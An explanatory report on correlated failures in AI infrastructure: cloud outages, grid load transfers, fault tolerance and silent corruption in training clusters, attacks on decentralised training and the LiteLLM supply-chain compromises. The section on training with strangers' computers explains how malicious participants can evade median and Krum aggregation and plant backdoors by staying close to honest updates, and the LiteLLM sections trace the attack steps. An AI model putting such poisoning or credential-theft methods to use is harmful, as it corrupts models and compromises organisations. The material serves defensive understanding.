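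Those conditions arose partly from Microsoft's redundancy. The company runs two separate gateway systems of different designs so that services can move between them when one has trouble. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams moved from the alternative gateway to the primary one, which also handles email. Nearly 14% of the primary gateway's servers were already out of service for another reason. When North American traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to freeze.

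The traffic system then redirected requests from the frozen servers to healthy ones, as it does in any server failure. According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), the extra traffic triggered the same bug in the healthy servers. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the later and fuller report, applies that figure to North America only. Barriers between groups of servers should have kept the failure local, but a separate fault stopped them from working.

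Recovery was slow for a similar reason. Waiting traffic overloaded the servers that came back, and they froze again. Microsoft's rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers took servers out of service in groups, restarted them, installed a repair and restarted them again. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) lists cancelled operations in British hospitals and disrupted courts in Singapore and the Philippines. The email stayed in queues and was not lost. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to make its failure zones smaller and to change how traffic moves when servers fail.

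Using gateways of different designs should have protected against this kind of bug, and the alternative gateway may well not have had it. But a second system helps only if traffic can move to it in time, and that day traffic had moved from the alternative gateway to the one with the bug.

### When the cooling or the power stops

Zones are supposed to contain faults in power and cooling, and in May 2026 an AWS zone in Northern Virginia did. Cooling failed at a data centre there and some equipment then lost power, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*. AWS's dashboard updates, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), reported that the failure affected only one of the region's zones. In July, a cooling failure likewise stopped three specialised Google services in one Dutch zone for more than twelve hours, according to Google Cloud (2026).

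The effect of the AWS failure on customers depended on how they had arranged their own systems. Two database companies got through it fairly easily. MongoDB's *AWS Availability Zone use1-az4 in US-EAST-1 Region is Impaired* (2026) records that its software was replacing affected machines with new ones in healthy zones. ScyllaDB (2026) at first reported a limited effect on some customers, and a few hours later reported stable operation and no data loss. But the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase went offline, according to The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia*. Even when the provider contains a failure to one zone, it can take down a customer's whole service if an essential part runs there.

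Google's London region had a more serious incident on 20 October 2026. One of its zones was in a building with two separate grid supplies, batteries, generators, and two controllers to start the generators, one active and one on standby. Google Cloud (2026) explains in unusual detail why these safeguards were not enough.

Workers had disconnected supply B for repairs, so the building was running on supply A alone. Then an underground cable outside the building failed and cut off A. The batteries could power the building for about five minutes, and the generators should have started in that time. But the sensors for supply B were on the grid side of the open breaker, where the cable was still live, so the active controller registered a healthy supply and sent no start signal. The standby controller ran identical logic and read the same sensors, so it also sent no start signal. Staff tried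 to transfer the load remotely, but the control system blocked them because of the same reading. They then began connecting a third, standby supply, but the batteries ran out before they finished.

In beta-factor terms, the second controller protected against a broken controller but not against a wrong rule. The rule was probably harmless while both supplies were connected. Google has since set out to check the controllers at its other sites with similar layouts for the same fault.

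The power cut affected one zone, but customers in the other two noticed it too. Programs that had lost their machines all moved to the neighbouring zones at once and used up the spare capacity there. Parts of the regional control plane also kept calling components in the dead zone and waiting for replies.

Google's own services varied a good deal in how well they coped:

- The database service Bigtable switched to other zones automatically where customers had paid for copies there and the copies had room.
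- The data-processing service Dataflow sent almost all new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute.
- Some AlloyDB databases that should have failed over promptly waited up to 95 minutes to start, because the notice of the failure arrived late.
- Apigee X, which manages traffic between programs, keeps three copies of its data and needs a majority of them. A scheduling mistake had put two of the three in the zone that lost power, so the affected clusters returned errors for more than seven hours.

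Anyone who only counted Apigee's copies would have thought the service had redundancy. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card or withdraw cash for several hours, and that courts in England and Wales lost a video system for remote hearings.

Weather can be the shared cause too. In July 2022, during a record heatwave, several redundant cooling systems at another London data centre failed at the same time. Some customers' machines took more than 35 hours to recover, according to Google Cloud (2022).

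### Leaving the grid together

On one day in July 2024 and another in July 2026, many data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power at almost the same moment. Their equipment mostly worked as designed, but the simultaneous switch put the grid at risk.

When a power line has a fault, automatic equipment disconnects it, then tries to reconnect it several times in case the fault has cleared. If the line is permanently damaged, each attempt makes the voltage dip across the surrounding area. *Incident Review*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, describes how a failed surge protector on one line caused six dips in 82 seconds on 10 July 2024. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second.

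A data centre's batteries can easily cover a dip that short. But many of the data centres were also set to switch to backup power after repeated dips, typically three within a minute, and to stay there until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared at that moment, out of roughly 1,500 megawatts lost in all, and did not return for hours. The rule is sensible for a single building, since repeated dips may mean worse is coming, but when many neighbouring buildings use it, one damaged line can make them all disconnect from the grid at once.

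A sudden loss of demand leaves a grid with too much power, which raises its frequency and voltage and can damage equipment or force generators to disconnect. Data Center Dynamics counted 60 data centres in the 2024 event and said it nearly caused power cuts. NERC, however, found that voltage and frequency never reached dangerous levels, although operators had to bring the voltage down. It was more concerned about how much larger such an event could become.

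A much larger transfer happened two years later, on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power. It was the largest in the history of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Based on figures in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), this was nearly 4% of all the power PJM was then supplying. It was more than a fifth of the power supplied by Dominion, the local utility. A conductor had pulled loose from a line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made a joint overheat. According to Dominion's preliminary timeline, the demand left the grid in two waves about a minute apart. PJM says the voltage rose when the first data centres disconnected, and the high voltage then caused others to disconnect.

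PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the data centres were back on the grid within half an hour. PJM quotes Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, as saying that the data centres are "disconnecting too early". NERC is preparing rules for large computing sites, but a minimum standard for staying connected through a dip isn't due until 2027. (Training runs strain the grid in another way, by making a site's demand swing up and down.)

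Neither event seems to have stopped much computing, so backup power partly succeeded both times. But in each case a whole district of data centres depended on its batteries and generators at once. A defect like the one in London, in a common model of generator or controller, would have shown up in many buildings at the same time.

### Drone strikes on three zones

The distance between zones protects against accidents, but Iran's attacks in March 2026 were deliberate. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in the UAE region went offline. It cites the Uptime Institute in calling the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

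AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged buildings and power equipment, and that water from fire-fighting had caused further damage, Fortune (2026) reports. According to AWS updates quoted by 404 Media, the fire brigade at one UAE site shut off both the main power and the generators while it fought the fire, so the generators could not provide backup power.

TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that losing two zones out of three defeats the usual disaster plan. A customer who had spread a service over two of the three UAE zones, chosen at random, had a one-in-three chance of picking the two that went down. A database with one copy in each zone would also have stopped if it needed a majority of its copies to agree.

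AWS's zones in Bahrain failed weeks apart. After the damage in March, AWS advised customers there to move to other regions, and most did before trouble at a second zone in April took the whole region offline. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the company later admitted the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services "are designed to withstand". A formula that treats failures as simultaneous or independent doesn't fit this case, because the first loss made the second much more likely but also gave people time to act.

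In September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that work was continuing on the other two UAE zones, including one that had not gone offline on 1 March. Customers with a backup in another part of the world could restore their data from it. The UAE has since been reconsidering its plans for a major AI data-centre project, and its options include spreading the buildings out and putting some underground.

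### Rival chatbots, shared sites

In early September 2026, several AI chatbots had outages at nearly the same time. Competing AI companies sometimes share facilities. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and xAI, which makes Grok, both use a site in Memphis, Tennessee, so a power or cooling fault there could in principle affect both at once.

The shared site is not enough to establish what happened in September. It could explain only the failure of services using the affected part of the site at the time. Other chatbots might have failed because the companies shared a cloud or network supplier, or because users who found one chatbot down moved to the others and overloaded them, much as displaced programs filled the neighbouring zones in London.

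Several chatbots can fail on the same day by chance more often than it may seem. Suppose five chatbots each have some trouble on one day in ten, independently of one another. At least three of them would then have trouble on the same day about three times a year. Failures within the same few minutes would be far rarer by chance, so the exact times help show whether the failures share a cause. It also helps if operators report which part failed.

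The Microsoft outage is a better-documented example of rivals failing together. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer connectors that let their models read a customer's Microsoft 365 email and calendar, and both connectors returned errors that day, International Business Times UK reports. The shared cause was a supplier's software, not the chatbots' own data centres.

### Why famous outages give no rate

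The cases above are a selection of the worst, so counting them would not show how often data centres fail together. AWS promises a public report only after an event with broad and significant effects, such as a total power failure or the failure of a large share of control-plane requests. Smaller failures may leave only a few lines on a status page, and a successful failover may leave no public trace. Cloudflare's second power cut is well documented mainly because the company was pleased with the result.

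News coverage can make faults seem far more likely to spread than they are. Suppose that 1,000 faults each take down one zone and another ten take down several, so that about 1% of faults spread. If all ten of these make the news but only 20 of the others do, a third of the reported faults will be ones that spread. Using that figure in the beta-factor formula would overestimate the risk from shared causes more than thirtyfold. The public record can also understate the risk, since a company that runs private data centres for its own models may never publish its failures.

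A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of zones in service and how long each has run. Even with one, past rates would be a poor guide where conditions are changing quickly. In Northern Virginia, about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid at once in July 2024 and again in February 2025, compared with 3,800 megawatts in July 2026.

Surveys avoid some of this selection because they include outages that never made the news. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data-centre operators every year, has repeatedly found that power problems are the most common cause of serious outages. This is consistent with the cases above, where software often spread the failure, because the survey mostly covers what operators say went wrong in their own buildings. A bug like the one in DynamoDB's address system leaves the power on in every building. A tally of causes also cannot show how often a second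 site failed with the first. Estimating that would require each provider's full log of zone failures, including the ones that customers never noticed, and a record of which other zones were down at the time.

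## Which errors does a training cluster correct, and which does it miss?

A training cluster recovers automatically from most faults that stop a job. It is much worse at catching a chip that keeps running but produces wrong numbers, because the job continues and the numbers often look plausible.

### Why one failure stops every chip

An online service can lose a machine and carry on, because other machines run copies of it. In training, thousands of chips work on a single calculation. At each step, groups of chips process different pieces of text, and each group computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change:

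new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so it is split across a group of chips, which may number in the thousands. In synchronous training, many such groups work in parallel, and none can start the next step until the average of all their gradients is ready. If one chip fails, its group can't finish the step and all the other groups have to wait.

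The usual remedy is to restart from a checkpoint. Software stops the job, swaps in a spare machine, reconnects the chips and reloads the last saved weights. Any steps since then have to be repeated. Saving more often means repeating less, but each save can hold up training too. A standard approximation for the best interval is

√(2 × time to save × time between failures)

If a save takes 30 seconds and the job fails every three hours, the best interval is about 13 minutes.

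Failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained Llama 3, covers 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, the type of chip that most companies use for training. The job had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. If interruptions are independent and in proportion to the number of GPUs, that is one per GPU every 5.8 years. Dividing by the number of GPUs gives the time between interruptions for a job of any size:

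| GPUs | Expected time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 years |
| 1,024 | 2 days |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |

Real clusters can be interrupted much more often than the table suggests. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between interruptions for a job on 1,024 GPUs, and Meta now estimates 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. The rate also depends on the software, the network and the age of the design, so the table is only a rough guide.

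Llama 3's training cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training despite unexpected interruptions. Hardware caused or probably caused about 78% of these interruptions, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

### Restarting only the broken part

Restarting the whole training job after every failure becomes impractical on the largest clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's full restarts took up to 10 minutes at that scale, partly because reconnecting so many GPUs is slow. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart would leave only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

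Meta's solution is to split the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, while the others keep training on their own share of the text. The restarted replica copies the current weights from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zeros for one step. It is then in sync with the others. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful training time to 80%. A smaller test on 256 GPUs found no significant harm to the finished model.

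Google does something similar with its own chips, TPUs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), by Google's Gemini Team, reports hardware interruptions several times an hour, each of which delayed training by tens of seconds, down from 10 minutes or more. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), by Wan, Liu and colleagues, describes a system at TikTok's owner that can save a checkpoint at every step while adding less than 0.9% to training time. The system keeps backups on machines outside the originals' failure domain.

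| Training job | Chips | Share of time in use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 GPUs | More than 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month job (2025) | 9,600 GPUs | Up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93.4% |
| Meta, full restarts (2026) | About 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% |
| Meta, full restarts (2026) | About 100,000 GPUs | 44% |
| Meta, partial restarts (2026) | About 100,000 GPUs | 80% |

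The companies don't all measure the same thing. Google's 93.4% is the share of time its chips spent computing, and about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or steps that engineers later undid. Even so, these are good results for machines that break several times a day or more. The main problem with recovery is now the computing time it wastes, and a fifth of the time on 100,000 GPUs is a lot to lose.

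Recovery is fast when software can detect what broke. Wan and colleagues counted about 38,000 failures with a clear error over three months, and locating the cause typically took 2 to 15 minutes. Almost 6,000 other failures gave no clear signal, and most of these were jobs that hung. Finding one GPU that computed incorrectly took more than eight hours of stress testing.

### Wrong numbers in a shared update

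Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. Meta's replicas protect against a GPU that stops, but offer little protection against this. Each replica processes different text, so the gradients differ even when every chip is healthy, and a corrupted gradient doesn't stand out unless it is extreme. Once the replicas have averaged their gradients, they all have the same wrong weights, so comparing the weights doesn't reveal the error either.

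Such faults are rare for any one chip but routine for a large cluster. Google expected them to affect its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate even though the chips are quite different. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure.

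Silent corruption and related numerical errors caused 37 interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU cluster. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven machines, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment. The manufacturer's analysis points to wear, as heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. The failures are therefore less independent than they look, and a company that buys its GPUs together and runs them equally hard could see many of them start to degrade in the same year.

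The faults are also easy to mistake for software bugs. In some cases, a wrong number crashed the program much later, in code that had nothing wrong with it. In another case, ByteDance's engineers ran one job ten times from the same checkpoint, and the training error jumped in six of the runs, often at different steps. A software bug would normally cause a failure at the same point each time.

### How much damage the errors do

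*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic experiment so far. The team obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both. They fixed every source of randomness, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

During pretraining, the training error on the faulty machines was nearly identical to that on the healthy ones, but the weights steadily drifted apart. However, when the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further for a particular task), most of the faulty machines produced about the same accuracy as the healthy one. Their models' answers differed from those of the healthy machine's model no more than answers differ between models trained on the same examples in a different order.

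A model trained on one faulty machine did much worse, scoring zero on a reading-comprehension task where the healthy machine's model scored 91%. Its training error had jumped near the end of the run. Training error on two other machines jumped earlier, and those models had time to recover. The machine that produced the zero score trained a good model on another task.

In some ways this experiment overstates the danger, because each model trained entirely on one faulty machine. In a real cluster, averaging across thousands of healthy chips would dilute a small error. But the runs were short, and a very large error would still distort the average. Many training programs limit the total length of each update, which keeps the step small but shrinks the healthy part as well as the corrupted part.

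The size of an error depends on which bit is wrong. Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, so a wrong digit changes the value slightly, while a wrong exponent can multiply it enormously. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately flipped bits while training small models on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent measurably worsened the result. The most harmful were in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. They sometimes raised the gradient's overall size from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹. Errors in the forward pass, which produces predictions, did little lasting harm to the model's accuracy.

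In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found an exception in the forward pass. Errors in the calculation that decides which earlier words the model attends to caused lasting deviations in training. Both studies injected artificial faults into small models, so they are better evidence of where training is fragile than of how often real faults do harm.

### Doing the sum twice

Zheng and colleagues found that temperature sensors, error counters and the memory's own error correction showed nothing unusual on defective GPUs. The only reliable way to detect a wrong sum is to repeat it and compare the results. This works only if healthy hardware gives exactly the same total both times. Often it doesn't, because computers round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Operators therefore fix the order. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*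 (2026) lists strict repeatability as a requirement for this reason, and at ByteDance strict repeatability slowed training by less than 0.01%.

Repeating everything is expensive, so operators look for ways to repeat less:

- Google repeats only steps with suspicious measurements. For Gemini 2.5 that was 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700.
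- Lei and colleagues use the fact that training programs already do some calculations twice to save memory. Their system compares the two results and adds spot checks on other calculations, for 0.86% extra time.
- Park, Kim and colleagues, in *SpareTrain*, do run every operation twice, but partly in time when the GPUs would otherwise be idle. It cost 3–14% on up to 32 GPUs.

Google's method adds little overhead but can't catch an error that leaves the measurements looking normal. Lei and colleagues' system covers more errors, and other checks at ByteDance found only one more faulty GPU. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out errors that every check missed.

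Testing chips before training does not reliably find the faulty ones. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, because many faults appear only when a chip runs particular calculations on particular numbers. One of their GPUs might fail every time on the right input, while another failed once in a hundred million attempts. Lei and colleagues report that the manufacturer's tests caught only two of eight faulty machines. This sample was harder for the tests because all eight machines had already passed such tests before joining the cluster.

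Once a check finds an error, operators remove the faulty machine and restart from a checkpoint saved before the fault. That checkpoint can be much older, because the training error may not rise until long after the first wrong number. Repeating a calculation can't reveal a bug in software that every chip runs.

### Buildings with less backup

A power cut is at least a visible failure, and Meta has accepted a higher risk of one to build faster. Meta's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025) describes a new type of data centre built from a metal frame under a stretched membrane. It gets all its power through a single main switch, while Meta's older buildings can draw on two. In 2025 Meta had to shut down one of its data centres after an excavator damaged a power pole.

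In 2023 both transformers at a substation overheated and took three months to restore, but the older design kept the servers in Meta's traditional buildings running. Meta writes that a failure that severe would be "catastrophic" for the new buildings.

For training alone, this may be a reasonable trade-off. A job that restarts several times a day loses little from one more interruption, as long as the power comes back soon. But the buildings share a region with Meta's other services. Meta keeps enough spare capacity in a region to withstand the loss of one failure domain of up to about 3 megawatts. One of the new buildings contains ten such domains, and Meta expects that losing all 30 megawatts at once would take down the whole region. In the worst case, it would also disable storage that training jobs in neighbouring regions need.

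Meta tries to limit correlated failures by choosing carefully where to place the parts of a system. For example, one of its storage systems keeps five copies and needs three working, so no building should hold more than two, which leaves three if a building fails. Meta also tests such arrangements in drills by switching off parts of its infrastructure.

### Thousands of chips pausing together

Synchronous training also makes the chips' power demand rise and fall together. When tens of thousands of GPUs wait for a checkpoint or for the average gradient, they all use less power until they resume work. Meta saw power swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.

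These swings in power demand may now be damaging equipment. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg story based on interviews with more than three dozen power specialists, reports worn-out batteries, broken cranks in gas engines and cracked turbines. Some batteries that operators had installed to smooth the swings needed replacing within months or even weeks, according to the Uptime Institute and others. Operators can also smooth the swings by running meaningless calculations on the GPUs during pauses, but this wastes electricity.

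Some of the evidence is thin. One unnamed person described the cracked turbines at xAI's site in Memphis, and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, did not respond to Bloomberg. Another unnamed person, involved in financing data centres, said some of the centres were running only about 80% of the time. Several of the named experts sell equipment that would fix the problem. The basic mechanism is well established, but nobody has published a count of damaged sites.

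If the damage is common, it weakens backup power, and counting generators would not reveal this. A site's batteries and generators that absorb the same swings wear out at a similar rate, so several could be close to failure when the grid supply stops.

### Training with strangers' computers

Within one company, a wrong gradient is nearly always an accident. Some projects instead train a model on computers that belong to many owners, any of whom could send a wrong gradient deliberately.

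Plain averaging lets any single participant shift the result by a large amount. If seven honest participants propose changes of −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to one weight, the average is 0.23. If an eighth sends −100, the average becomes −12.3. A participant who can guess what the others will send can move the average to any value.

Robust averaging rules limit this. One takes the median separately for each weight. With the −100 included, the median is 0.15, close to the honest median of 0.2. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues proposed another rule, Krum, which keeps one participant's whole update and ignores the rest. If at most f of n participants are malicious, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. It would never choose an update of −100, which is far from all the others.

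Both rules discount updates that are far from the rest, so attackers can do better by staying close. Suppose four malicious participants join the seven honest ones and all send −0.1, well within the honest range. The median falls from 0.2 to 0, so the weight doesn't change. Krum selects −0.1, the wrong direction, because the four identical updates are so close to each other. The plain average, 0.11, is closer to the honest result than either the median or Krum's choice.

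No single step of this kind does much harm, but training has many thousands of steps, and the attackers can push the model in the same direction at each one. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch and colleagues showed that a fifth of the participants could plant backdoors in small image classifiers this way without reducing the classifiers' accuracy. When honest participants have different kinds of text, their gradients differ more, which makes malicious gradients harder to detect. A stricter rule would also discard honest but unusual contributions.

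Recent language model projects have relied less on comparing updates and more on checking contributors' work. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, partly on computers that outsiders contributed. Those computers only generated practice answers, and trusted machines computed the updates from those answers. Software also checked traces of the model's internal values to confirm that the contributors had run the right model. This design keeps outsiders' gradients out of the average, but it limits outsiders to part of the training work.

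Gauntlet, a system that ran on the Bittensor network the same year, did accept updates from anyone and produced a model with 1.2 billion parameters. It tested contributions by measuring the model's error before and after applying them, and paid participants accordingly. This test should expose an update that makes the model generally worse, but it could miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

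A project can also redo a random sample of each participant's work, much as Google repeats suspicious steps. If it redoes one submission in ten, a participant who cheats 50 times has only about a 0.5% chance of avoiding every check. But different types of chip round numbers differently, so the project has to tolerate small mismatches, and a patient attacker can keep each change small enough to pass. Checking the arithmetic also won't catch a participant who computes a correct gradient from poisoned text.

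## How far can one compromised software component spread?

Even a company that would never accept gradients from outsiders runs a lot of third-party code. Its developers install packages from public registries, and those packages install others. An attacker who controls one popular package can reach thousands of machines within an hour or two. It is much harder to find out how many of the machines' owners suffer real damage than how many machines were reached.

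The best-documented case in AI is LiteLLM, a library that lets an application switch between model providers. Attackers published malicious releases of it in March and October 2026. Many companies run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that forwards all their requests to AI providers and stores the keys to their accounts. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, found LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026). An attacker who breaks into one gateway may get the keys to several AI providers, along with any other credentials on the machine.

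### March: in through the security scanner

LiteLLM's developers checked their software for known vulnerabilities with Trivy, a free scanner from the company Aqua Security. Trivy ran inside LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes each release. A criminal group called TeamPCP used the scanner to reach LiteLLM's users:

1. In late February the attackers stole an access token from Trivy's project on GitHub, the site where its developers keep their code. Akamai (2026) traces the theft to a badly configured automated job.
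2. Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but over a few days and not all at once. In Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, Aqua acknowledges that the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new ones.
3. On 19 March the attackers moved version labels in Trivy's GitHub project so that they pointed to a malicious release, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes.
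4. LiteLLM's pipeline fetched the malicious Trivy automatically. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python software.
5. On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used that token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

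The attackers never changed LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so anyone who inspected it would have found nothing wrong. The downloaded file would also have matched PyPI's published fingerprint, because the attackers had uploaded it with a genuine token and PyPI had computed the fingerprint from that upload.

PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) attributes the LiteLLM compromise to a "mutable reference". LiteLLM's pipeline fetched Trivy by a label, which whoever controlled Trivy's project could move to different code. LiteLLM's developers, like many of their users, were compromised because they automatically accepted whatever their supplier published next.

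The attack also spread to tools from the security company Checkmarx, which TeamPCP compromised on 23 March. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces a malicious release of Telnyx, a package for a communications service, to the same Trivy compromise. The data stolen from LiteLLM's users included credentials for publishing other software, so each new victim could have given the attackers another package to poison.

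The exposure might have lasted much longer if the attackers had written better code. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, noticed the attack because his computer ran out of memory. Snyk attributes this to a bug that made the malware keep starting new copies of itself.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM's developers tightened their release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists short-lived publishing credentials, signed images and a release account that worked only from one laptop in the office. Seven months later an attacker got past these safeguards, starting with a key the company had exposed by accident.

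On 27 May someone added a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes LiteLLM's own analysis of what happened next. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and took the organisation owner's GitHub token, which gave access to every LiteLLM repository. The attacker then ran build jobs that exposed similar tokens from two engineers.

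Normally, a release needed approval from the account tied to the laptop. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could approve a release that another had started, because it wanted to send customers bug fixes every day. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Requiring two people is a form of redundancy, but here it had a common-cause failure, because the owner's token had given the attacker a way to obtain the others.

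LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 on 21 October. PyPI offered it from 11:39 UTC until about 13:20, and Wiz reported roughly 49,000 downloads. The pipeline also published malicious Docker images, which are packages containing a program and everything it needs to run. Those remained available until 14:20, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*.

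The signature on the release was genuine, but it proved only that LiteLLM's pipeline had made the release. The build records for the Docker image gave the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", but the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". An automatic check for the exact name could have rejected the image, but a person glancing at the record might easily have missed the extra hyphen.

### Downloads, stolen files and victims

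Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports that Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious March versions in 46 minutes. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month at the time, or about 100,000 in an average 46 minutes. The malicious downloads therefore equaled nearly half the total expected in that time. In October, when the package had about 23 million downloads a week, the share was only about a fifth. More users may have pinned their versions by then, though both averages ignore the time of day and the download counts came from different tools.

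Download counts can overstate how many users a compromised package reached. An automated build may install the same package dozens of times a day on temporary machines, and security scanners and registry mirrors download packages too. According to Martin's article, the October attack is believed to have hit "tens of thousands of users", but 49,000 downloads could come from far fewer. The count can also understate the spread, since one downloaded copy may end up in an image that a company runs on hundreds of machines.

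In August the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that the archive contains 433,909 files, of which the company linked 118,829 to 2,488 corporate domains, or about 48 files per domain. The linked files were dumps from build machines, each recording the settings and secrets that the malware found there.

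These dumps outnumber the downloads by more than two to one. One installation may have produced several dumps, because the malware could run many times. Some of the files may have come from the Trivy attack, which used similar credential-stealing code and the same collection infrastructure.

CloudSEK, another security company, estimated that the attack affected about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. The pipeline figure is so close to Hudson Rock's count of files that it may well be a count of files too. If every file were a separate pipeline, each download would have had to reach about nine pipelines. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that CloudSEK describes its figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*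 (2026), an AI incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, gives 434,000 pipelines as the attack's impact without that warning.

Hudson Rock's figure of 2,488 could be too high, because a company's domain can appear in a file when a contractor used its email address, even if the malware never ran on the company's own machines. The figure could also be too low. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) reports that many dumps contain no email address, domain or machine name, so nobody can identify or warn their owners.

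| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | 36% of cloud environments | Environments with any version of LiteLLM |
| Downloads, March | 46,996 | Times a machine or mirror fetched a malicious version |
| Downloads, October | About 49,000 | The same |
| Stolen files, March | 433,909 | Files in the archive, many with no identifiable owner |
| Corporate domains, March | 2,488 | Domains that Hudson Rock linked to build-machine dumps |
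| Reconstructed exposure, March | About 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 pipelines | CloudSEK's estimate, not confirmed harm |

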